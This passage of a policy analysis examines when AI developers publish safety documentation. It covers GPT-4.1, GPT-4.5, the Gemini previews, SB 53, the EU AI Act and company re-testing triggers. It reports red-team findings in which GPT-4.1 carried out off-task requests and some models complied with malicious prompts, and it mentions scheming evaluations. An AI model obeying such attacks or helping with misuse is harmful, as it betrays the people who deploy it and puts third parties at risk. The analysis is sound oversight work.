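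SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, ran tests that were closer to what a card might contain. It published the results in *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), eight days after the release. SplxAI set up GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as the chatbot of an invented finance company, with strict instructions to protect passwords and stay on topic, and ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks in 11 categories.

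GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o when given instructions written for GPT-4o. When SplxAI edited the instructions to follow OpenAI's advice for the new model, GPT-4.1 failed three times as many as GPT-4o. It carried out nearly 30% of the requests that fell outside the chatbot's job, against about 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks only after SplxAI rewrote the instructions from scratch. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist on the project, told CyberScoop that the rewrite took four to five hours and that he expected many businesses to switch models without doing one.

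SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and it did not publish all of its test scenarios. Many of the failures it shows are mild, such as a finance chatbot answering a trivia question or converting units. It did usefully find that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more literally, so a list of prohibitions that worked for GPT-4o may be incomplete for GPT-4.1. Jurinčić objected that OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o and should have known that businesses would use it widely.

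A card might have falsely reassured these businesses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card includes several tests of whether a model obeys a developer's instructions when a user tries to get around them. On the simplest of these, GPT-4.1's published score is slightly better than GPT-4o's earlier one, the opposite of what SplxAI found. OpenAI's test gives the model messages that directly contradict each other, while SplxAI's attacks mostly exploited unclear instructions.

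The most direct evidence on OpenAI's argument comes from a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude 4 Opus, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked more concerning than either Claude model tested and would cooperate with misuse. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* adds that those three were the most likely to comply with malicious prompts, including some about terrorist attacks and bioweapons. Anthropic ran these tests on GPT-4.1 itself, without any insecure code.

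So o3 was a poor stand-in for GPT-4.1 on willingness to help with misuse, even if it was the stronger model. GPT-4o was a better stand-in, and its appearance in the same group fits Heidecke's claim of parity. System cards usually cover this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card, for example, includes results on disallowed requests and jailbreaks, as well as outside evaluator Apollo Research's tests of whether the model would scheme to reach a goal.

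### GPT-4.5 and the deleted sentence

A rule that only frontier models get a system card would have excluded GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it on February 27, 2025, with a full card, and wrote in the original version of that card that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". OpenAI explained that the model added no new frontier capabilities compared with the earlier reasoning models, and did worse than o1, o3-mini and the research tool deep research on most tests for severe risks.

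Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that OpenAI deleted the sentence within hours, for unclear reasons. *GPT-4.5*, an analysis by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, also notes that the updated card lacks the line, and argues that OpenAI was wrong to include it. GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the public had ever been able to try. Lambert put its training compute at about ten times GPT-4's, though OpenAI has not published the figure.

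OpenAI and Lambert were both right, but in different senses of "frontier". They disagreed about what the term should measure, not about how good GPT-4.1 was, since Lambert agreed that it was middling at code and technical work.

| Meaning of "frontier" | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches OpenAI's best released models | No, on most severe-risk tests | No, except on some coding |
| Matches OpenAI's best models, released or not | No | No |
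| Matches the industry's best released models | Probably not | Probably not |
| Is more capable than GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Has about ten times GPT-4's training compute | Yes, by outside estimates | Unknown |

Judgments of how the two models compare with the rest of the industry rest on early comparisons. Kahn noted that GPT-4.5 appeared to lag Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* places GPT-4.1 behind Google's and Anthropic's models on coding benchmarks. These rankings leave out GPT-4.5's unusually good recall of facts and the record score OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1 on a test of understanding long videos.

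GPT-4.5 was tested thoroughly, whatever OpenAI called it. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to an earlier version of the model for seven days and estimated that it could complete tasks of around 30 minutes with 50% reliability. OpenAI's own testers found that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and they rated it medium risk overall. It solved 53% of high-school-level hacking challenges but only 2% of professional ones.

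OpenAI then documented GPT-4.1 far less, although GPT-4.1 was replacing GPT-4.5 in the API. In the GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI gave developers three months to move off GPT-4.5, saying GPT-4.1 was similar or better in many key areas at much lower cost. The announcement's table shows GPT-4.1 beating GPT-4.5 by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4.5 scored 38.0%. (The text gives the gap as 26.6 points, apparently by mistake.) GPT-4.5 stayed slightly ahead on science questions and on a test built from paid freelance programming jobs.

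Scale is a sensible reason to treat GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 differently. GPT-4.5 came from OpenAI's largest pre-training effort so far, and nobody could be sure beforehand what the extra scale would produce. A model trained on much less compute is less likely to surprise its developer. But Heidecke's argument was about GPT-4.1's rank below o3, not its absolute scale. On rank alone, OpenAI could have skipped the GPT-4.5 card as well, so its practice in February was better than the rule it gave in April.

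### When the stronger model is secret

The comparison with o3 also shows a loophole in the relative sense. On April 14, outsiders could not use o3 or read its card. Both became available two days later, well before Heidecke made the comparison in May. With a longer gap, a company could use a secret model to argue that none of its public models were at the frontier.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months and releases each one six months after finishing it. By the time each model comes out, the next one has been finished for two months. If the frontier is the best model the company has, released or not, no public release ever counts as a frontier model, even if each one is far better than anything customers could use before. This happens whenever the delay before release is longer than the gap between new models.

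The models also escape a duty to report on public releases while they are secret, even though they are at the frontier then. GPT-4.5 may be a partial example. Interconnects suggests that it had finished training long before its release and that OpenAI was already using it to help train other models. If so, it could have been the company's best model for a while without outsiders having any report on it. By its release, the reasoning models had overtaken it and OpenAI could call it "not a frontier model". The timing is informed guesswork, based partly on the model's knowledge ending in 2023.

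One fix would be to let a company compare a release only with models it has already documented publicly. Under that rule, OpenAI could have cited o1 or o3-mini on April 14, but not o3. A company that wanted to use a stronger secret model for the comparison would first have to publish a card for it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview showed that this is possible. Outsiders could at least check the comparison, though they would still be reading about a different model with different training and refusals.

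Comparing a release with the industry's models instead of the company's own closes part of the loophole, because a company does not know how good its rivals' secret models are and in practice can only compare its release with their public ones. But this comparison brings back the problem of the company that stays just behind the leader, and a rival's card does not describe how this company's model responds to jailbreaks.

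A fixed compute threshold does not change when somebody trains a better model in secret, but it requires a figure that outsiders can check. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 includes prices, benchmark scores and response speed, but not training compute.

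## Preview, experimental and beta labels

A rule that applies to released models needs to specify when a model counts as released. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, started charging for it in April as a "preview", and declared it stable in June. Any of these dates could count as the release date. Google cited the experimental label as its reason for not publishing a model card, although anyone could use the model.

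### What a preview label can mean

Developers use "preview", "experimental" and "beta" loosely. The labels may mean that few people have access, that the developer will soon replace the model, that its safeguards are unfinished, or only that customers get no promise of reliable service. These conditions affect risk very differently.

Having few users lowers the risk. Suppose one user in a million would try to use a model for a serious crime. A trial with fifty testers would almost certainly include nobody like that, while a free app with 20 million users would include about twenty. A developer can also vet fifty people, which may matter more than the size of the group, since a single capable and malicious user could cause the worst harms.

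A preview's short availability lowers the risk less than one might expect, because the developer usually replaces the preview with a similar model, and anyone who got dangerous help from it still has that help after it is withdrawn. Short availability does make a long report less useful, since the report soon describes a model that nobody can use.

If "experimental" means the developer is still working on the model's filters or safety training, the release is riskier, which is a reason to publish more about the model or let fewer people use it.

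The lack of a service guarantee matters to a business that needs its software to keep working, but it has almost nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous. The tighter usage limits that often come with a preview might slow a malicious user a little.

Google defines its experimental and preview labels mostly by the service developers can expect. According to Google's *Experimental models* page in March 2025, these models were not for production use, Google could swap one for another without notice, and an experimental model might never become stable. They were nevertheless available to all users. By July 2026, Google's list of models described previews as suitable for production, typically with billing enabled and at least two weeks' notice before withdrawal. Neither page mentions weaker safeguards or fewer safety tests. When Google changed labels in its Gemini app from experimental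 to preview, it told 9to5Google that these were only name changes.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on March 25, 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, announced it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. The post included benchmark results but nothing about safety. Anyone could use the model for free in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* reports that the company opened it to all users of the app before the end of the month, so the experimental label did not limit the model to a small group of users.

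On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model an experimental release. This account comes from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against Google's handling of the release. According to Google's release log, the company added a paid "preview" version for developers the next day and kept the experimental version free. Both names end in the date 03-25, and Google later treated them as one model in its model card. Google was therefore charging for the model a day after calling it experimental, and still had not published a card.

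The card came out on April 16, three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that it was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing or had decided to hold back the results until the model reached all its users. According to PauseAI, Google revised the card on April 28 to mention outside testers but did not name them.

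Google released a new preview version on May 6 and automatically moved developers who were using the March preview onto it. Three days later it revised the card again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) ran to 17 pages and covered both versions. It included results from Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The March version, which Google had released to the public as an experiment, reached none of these levels, but it did reach the early-warning threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

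Google tested the May version less thoroughly. It reran its automated content-safety tests, the child-safety checks and some of the cybersecurity tests. It relied on the March version's results for biological and other weapons, AI research and deception.

Another preview version followed on June 5, and Google released the stable version on June 17, twelve weeks after opening the model to the public. A longer report appeared in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.

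### Google's defence

Google said its policy was to publish one detailed technical report per model family once the family was generally available, and shorter model cards until then. It told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In response to the lawmakers' letter, Google told Nolan that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

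The May card also contains a technical argument that helps Google's case:

1. Google sets each early-warning threshold well below the matching critical level.
2. If a model stays below the warning threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level.
3. Google's tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 therefore gave it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

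The prediction was right, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed one warning threshold but no critical level, which is how a safety margin should work. That margin is a reasonable argument for releasing the model before every new test is complete, but a poor one for withholding results. Outsiders could not check the prediction or learn about the cybersecurity warning until Google published the results.

It is also unclear which tests Google had finished by March 25. The spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. In the card, those terms mostly describe checks on content and behaviour. Google DeepMind lists the tests for dangerous capabilities separately and gives no dates for them. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor ruled out that Google had run those tests by March 25.

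Waiting to report on a whole family has another drawback. Bankston noted that Google might no longer publish separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. One report per family makes sense if the members are alike, but outsiders can find out whether they are only from the report.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a full card for GPT-4.5 even though it called the model a "research preview". Its reason for the label resembled Google's. It wanted to understand the model's strengths and limitations and see how people would use it. OpenAI ran automated tests for severe risks during training and again on the launched model. It addressed possible later changes in one sentence, warning that the exact scores of the model in use might vary slightly.

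OpenAI did not always publish a system card on release day. Earlier in 2025, it had released its deep research tool without a card and published one weeks later. The GPT-4.5 card still shows that a developer can document a preview model on the day it comes out.

### Google's previews since then

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, again as a preview. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* ranks it as the strongest model at its release among the 147 that the research group was tracking. This time Google published two safety documents in the same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and a *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on severe risks.

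Gemini 3 Pro never became a stable model. Google shut down the preview on March 9, 2026, after 16 weeks, and sent its users to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to its log. If Google had waited for general availability to publish the Gemini 3 report, as it did with the detailed Gemini 2.5 report, it would have published it after withdrawing the model, or not at all.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out as a preview on February 19, 2026, and was still a preview in July. Google offered it through six channels, including the Gemini app, the note-taking tool NotebookLM and its cloud service for businesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also appeared in February and describes a full evaluation under the company's framework. The model had passed the warning threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. On a set of AI research tasks it averaged 1.27, where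 1 represents a good human-written solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google judged this to be below its warning threshold for AI research.

The 3.1 card counts as full safety documentation because Google tested the new model in every area of severe risk that its framework covers. The card is only nine pages long, and it resembles an addendum in that Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data, known limitations and safeguards.

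A July 2026 claim that Gemini 3.5 had no comparable document is misleading, because Gemini 3.5 Flash had a model card. Flash, a faster and cheaper model, was the only general-purpose Gemini 3.5 model that Google listed that month. Google had promised a larger model, 3.5 Pro, for June, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026), but the July list did not include it. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists 3.5 Flash as stable, not as a preview, and gives its release date as May 19, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is dated the same month. The claim is correct only if it refers to a separate report on severe risks. In late July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page listed such a report for Gemini 3 Pro but none for any later model.

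These releases show that the label has little to do with a model's importance. In July 2026, Google's most capable Pro model was a preview and its fast, cheap model was stable. Google published model cards for both, so it no longer seemed to treat a preview label as a reason not to document a major model.

### When a model is released in law

Neither of the two main laws on this subject applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Under either law, an experimental label would be a weak excuse for releasing a covered model without full safety documentation.

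California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. It makes an exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The definition does not depend on price, label, number of users or any promise of service. *California SB 53*, a guide for developers by the law firm Nelson Mullins, mentions no other exception for previews.

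A developer could argue that it runs a public preview mainly to collect feedback, and that this counts as evaluating the model. That argument might be plausible for a small trial, but it would be hard to believe for a free app that people use for homework and office work, and harder still once the developer starts charging. The word "primary" matters because every company learns something from its users, so an exception for any evaluation at all would cover every release.

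The EU's AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available in the EU for the first time. This includes any supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the user pays. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A free preview from a company that sells AI therefore counts if people in the EU can use it. Since the definition refers to the first time a model is made available, the developer cannot wait for the stable version to treat the model as new if the preview already placed it on the market.

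A trial with fifty testers is harder to classify, because neither law sets a minimum number of users. Its classification depends mainly on what the testers are doing.

| Who gets the model | "Deploy" in SB 53 | "Placing on the market" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, through a free public preview | Almost certainly | Yes, if people in the EU can use it |
| Fifty experts hired to look for dangers | No | Probably not |
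| Fifty businesses that use it for daily work and report problems | Probably | Probably, if they are in the EU |

Some real previews resemble the last row. Anthropic's partners, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to defend computer systems, which is closer to using a model than to evaluating it. On this reading, giving a small, carefully chosen group access could require a transparency report in California, although the group's size limits the risk.

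### Should previews need less documentation?

The best argument for lighter documentation is that a preview is likely to change. Google released at least three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, and a full report on each would have repeated a lot. The results in the May card support Google's decision to rerun only some tests. On Google's newer set of cybersecurity challenges, the March version solved 21 of 48 and the May version solved 22. Google's automated check of text answers found slightly fewer violations in the May version. A short update to an existing card was probably enough for a change that small.

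This argument works for the second and third versions of a preview but not for the first, which has no earlier card of its own to update. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a new model that scored considerably better on Google's cybersecurity tests than Gemini 2.0, and the public had no safety results for it.

Developers can also argue that previews make the final model safer, because outside users find faults that internal tests miss. If every trial needed a full report first, a company might test privately for longer and then release the model to everyone at once. This is a serious concern for small trials and a good reason for the exception in SB 53. The argument is less convincing for open previews. They may well be a good way to find faults because so many people use the model, but those people face the same risks as users of a finished product.

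Within days of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release, *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model's ability to help people make biological weapons, or what it had found. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to having that ability, and Google was advertising a model that seemed to be better than theirs. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards.

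The later results were fairly reassuring. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave more detailed and accurate answers about dangerous biology than earlier models, but did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. Wachter's comparison is also somewhat unfair to Google, which said it had done some safety testing before the release. But Transformer was right about what outsiders knew at the time, and calling the model finished would not have changed how dangerous it was.

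Whether a model qualifies for lighter documentation should therefore depend more on how many people can use it, and how carefully the developer chooses them, than on its name. An exemption for anything called a preview would also be easy to abuse, since the developer chooses the label and decides how long to keep it. Google kept the preview label on Gemini 3 Pro for the entire time the model was available.

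## Model changes that trigger new evaluation under company safety frameworks

When a developer changes a model it has already tested, it must decide whether the old results still hold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make that decision under their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Each framework has a trigger clause that describes which new or changed models need fresh tests. All three companies put numbers in these clauses in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 they relied mostly on judgement.

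The companies make separate, looser promises about publishing results, so a company may have to evaluate an updated model again without having to tell the public what it found.

### The fourfold rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on May 14, 2025, and set a numerical trigger for further testing. Anthropic first had to make a quick preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had comprehensively assessed. It had to do more testing only if the model met that standard. It then had to map the likely threats, test versions of the model without safety training, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing.

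A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions:

- It showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to severe risks.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition applied.

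Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose a developer knows from earlier training runs how test scores rise with compute under its old method. It tests a new model and works out how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same score. If that amount is four times what the old model used, effective compute has risen fourfold. The developer might have doubled both the compute and the method's efficiency, or kept the compute the same and made the method four times as efficient.

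Anthropic planned to track this measure during pre-training. It had no similar measure for later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompts and tools, so it tracked those by the number of months that had passed.

The policy's growth estimates show how far apart the tests might have been. Anthropic estimated that compute for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms gave a further 2.8-fold gain. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11.8-fold a year. At that rate a fourfold rise takes a little under seven months, so the two conditions would have been met at about the same time. Anthropic also guessed that post-training improvements were worth about threefold a year, or 1.7-fold in six months. A model just short of both conditions could then be nearly seven times (4 × 1.7) ahead of the last one tested.

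OpenAI's first framework, a beta from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, among other occasions. In version 1.0 of its framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

When a model passed the fourfold mark, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment and write a Capability Report for its leaders, but passing the mark did not itself require the company to publish anything. Anthropic separately promised to release summaries of such reports when it deployed a model, and to publish model cards for "significant new models". It did not define "significant", and the same undefined word causes trouble in the White House commitments. If Anthropic kept a model in-house or deployed it only in a limited way, it expected to share evaluation details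 with a US government body instead.

### What to compare the new model with

The choice of comparison model can matter more than the size of the threshold. Suppose a company promises new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. It tests one model thoroughly, then releases three updates, each of which raises effective compute 1.6-fold. The third update has about 4.1 times the effective compute of the tested model, so it triggers new tests if the company compares it with that model, but not if the company compares it with the previous update.

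| Release | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the last model tested |
|---|---|---|
| First update | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Second update | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Third update | 1.6 | 4.1 |

If each update improves the model 1.6 times, no update will ever reach the fourfold limit when compared with the previous release. After ten updates, the model would be about 110 times ahead of the one the company tested, and the company would still not have been required to test again. If each update is instead compared with the last model tested, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the third update passes the limit, because 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 is about 4.1. With the same baseline, the second update would pass a limit of two, and the fourth would pass a limit of six.

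Any exact threshold also has a weakness, because nobody can measure effective compute precisely enough to settle close cases. In the example, the third update exceeds the threshold by only about 2%. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.55 instead of 1.6, the total would be 3.7, and the company could wait for the next update before running a new evaluation. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and warned that it might replace the concept.

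Anthropic's six-month condition would have helped here because it did not require any measurement. If the updates came two months apart, six months of improvements would have accumulated by the third update.

A company can also compare every later model with one fixed model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A fixed baseline captures the total change from many small updates. The drawback is that in a few years even a cheap model may clearly exceed the baseline, although the word "frontier" in Anthropic's promise could still exclude that model.

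### Why the companies moved away from numbers

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round three days late, which it said had allowed better elicitation (getting a model's best performance in a test). In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not rush. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Weak tests can lead a company to underestimate its models, so testing less often can be better if it improves the tests.

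The original policy also included a sixfold safety buffer, which proved too ambitious. Anthropic was supposed to show that a model would remain below a dangerous level even after considerably more scaling, so that the next test would come before the margin ran out. In one area of risk, the evaluations were not designed to establish this buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Without a reliable buffer, testing at fourfold intervals is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not guarantee that a model will be tested before it reaches a dangerous level.

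OpenAI had a different reason to change. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated April 15, 2025, the day after GPT-4.1 came out. In it, OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often than ever. Training compute was therefore becoming a worse guide to ability. OpenAI decided to run automated tests that it could repeat easily, and to add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts, where they seemed necessary.

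These are good reasons to distrust the numbers but weaker reasons to drop a deadline altogether, and Anthropic kept one. In its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, the company replaced the fourfold test but introduced regular reports on all its deployed models. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked in the policy, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

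### Anthropic's periodic reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The policy says these reports, "unlike system cards", will not come with each new model. This wording describes Anthropic's practice with system cards but does not commit the company to publishing one for every release.

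Each Risk Report covers all models, including small and cheap ones, that are publicly deployed on a chosen coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must give evaluation results and other evidence for every covered model, though it expects to analyse similar models together. A new release does not trigger this duty. If Anthropic published a report on July 1 with a coverage date of June 1, a model released on June 2 might not appear in a Risk Report until January 1, seven months later. A model released and withdrawn between two coverage dates would not have to appear in either report. This could happen, since Google withdrew its Gemini 3 Pro preview after 16 weeks.

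Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose severe risks it has already analysed in public. It is unusual for a company framework to have a separate trigger for publication. Anthropic can publish the analysis in a system card without waiting for the next Risk Report.

Since only publicly analysed models count, Anthropic cannot excuse a release by pointing to a stronger secret model.

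But Anthropic can publish an analysis of a model without testing it. If it published a short analysis of each of the three updates, arguing that each was only slightly better than the last and relying on the older results, each analysis would raise the baseline by a factor of 1.6. No update would be significantly more capable than all the models already analysed, even though the third would be four times ahead of the last fully tested model. The 2025 wording was better on this point, because only a comprehensive assessment could move the baseline. The regular Risk Reports limit the problem, since Anthropic has to revisit the evidence on every deployed model within months.

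Anthropic has a similar rule for models it uses only internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model called Model 2 alongside Claude Mythos 5. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Claude Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic's policy has no scale for ranking "noticeable" against "significant", so people who agree on all of Model 2's test scores could still disagree about whether a model like it needs its own analysis.

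### OpenAI's covered deployments

OpenAI's trigger depends mainly on fixed capability thresholds rather than on a comparison between models. OpenAI noted, when it defended its handling of GPT-4.1, that version 2 of its Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of these thresholds, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how OpenAI will keep the risk from a model that reaches a threshold low. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives meaningful help to novices trying to create known threats.

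OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that count:

- every frontier model it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system, including an important internal one, that substantially advances the capability frontier
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as new fine-tuning access or the release of its weights, if the old reports no longer fit
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

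A fixed threshold works well for catching capability gains that build up over many small updates. If OpenAI assesses whether each new model could plausibly reach the High threshold, it does not matter whether the model got there in one update or several. OpenAI took this approach in its GPT-5.1 addendum. The protection is lost if the company instead reasons that the last version was safe and the new one is only slightly better.

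The fourth example is harder to apply. "Unexpectedly" is an odd condition, because an update that OpenAI expected to be far more capable would be no less dangerous. The general rule should still cover that update, so the word may matter little. A more practical difficulty is that OpenAI can find an unexpected increase only by looking for one. A footnote adds that models OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. A company that runs few tests on its updates will rarely have such a reason.

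The footnote covers less than it once did. It applies only when OpenAI has found that the parent model does not reach High. OpenAI has treated its main reasoning models as High in biology and chemistry since GPT-5, so the footnote does not exempt models distilled from them.

OpenAI's framework requires every covered model to go through the automated tests before deployment. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI does not have to publish that report. It promises to publish results for "major deployments", including the scope of testing and its reasons for going ahead, but does not define "major". An incremental update could therefore require a full round of automated tests but no public document. This may well be right for many updates, but outsiders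 cannot tell whether OpenAI tested an update and found it harmless or never tested it.

OpenAI may change these rules. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites this preliminary evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In version 2, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the framework's highest level.

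On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still made that judgement under the Preparedness Framework, and linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well, so an evaluation triggered only by release would come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly sets separate protections for research, internal use and external release.

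### Google's two-part test

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on September 22, 2025, committed the company to a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model would need another assessment if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because such a change might alter the model's risks or undermine Google's reasons for accepting them. This commitment would last until Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one. The framework set no compute or time interval for new assessments.

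That last condition uses "frontier" in the relative sense again. Once a better model is out, Google no longer has to reassess improved versions of the older one under this clause, although people may still be using them. The wording also left unclear whether "a material increase in performance" meant an increase over the previous version or over the last version Google assessed.

Google settled that question in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026, which compares a model with the last checkpoint, or saved version, that went through a "critical capability assessment", Google's name for its full tests of severe risks. In the worked example, Google would have to consider the whole 4.1-fold rise at the third update and decide whether it was material.

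At the same time Google made the trigger narrower by adding a second condition. A later version now needs a full assessment only if:

1. it has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance; and
2. Google believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

The second condition makes sense for a model that improves a lot at translation or poetry. It could also excuse a model from new testing after a large improvement in a more dangerous area, if Google is confident that the model remains well below its thresholds. That confidence is justified if the old safety margin still holds, which a new test would check.

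Google screens for changes after a post-training run by comparing the new version with the last one it fully assessed, on features such as size, modality and general benchmark scores. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. This screening answers part of the objection to OpenAI's wording, because Google checks for changes instead of waiting for an unexpected one to appear. But the lighter tests are optional, and general benchmarks can miss a large improvement in one skill, such as GPT-4.1's improvement in repairing software.

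Under Google's framework, versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The March and May 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably count as one model, so today's rules would require a full assessment before the March release and a screening before the May one. Labeling the March version "experimental" would not have delayed the full assessment, because Google's exception is for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to the public.

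These duties all concern testing, and Google's framework does not commit it to publishing a report when it tests a model. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities", and it may also inform other organisations. The model cards Google published for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro went beyond what this disclosure clause requires.

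### The clauses side by side

| Framework | What triggers new tests | Comparison | Promise to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Last model comprehensively assessed | Summaries when it deploys a model; cards for "significant new models" |
| Anthropic, v3.4 (July 2026) | Inclusion in a periodic Risk Report | None for the periodic report | Report every 3–6 months; extra analysis if "significantly more capable" than all models publicly analysed |
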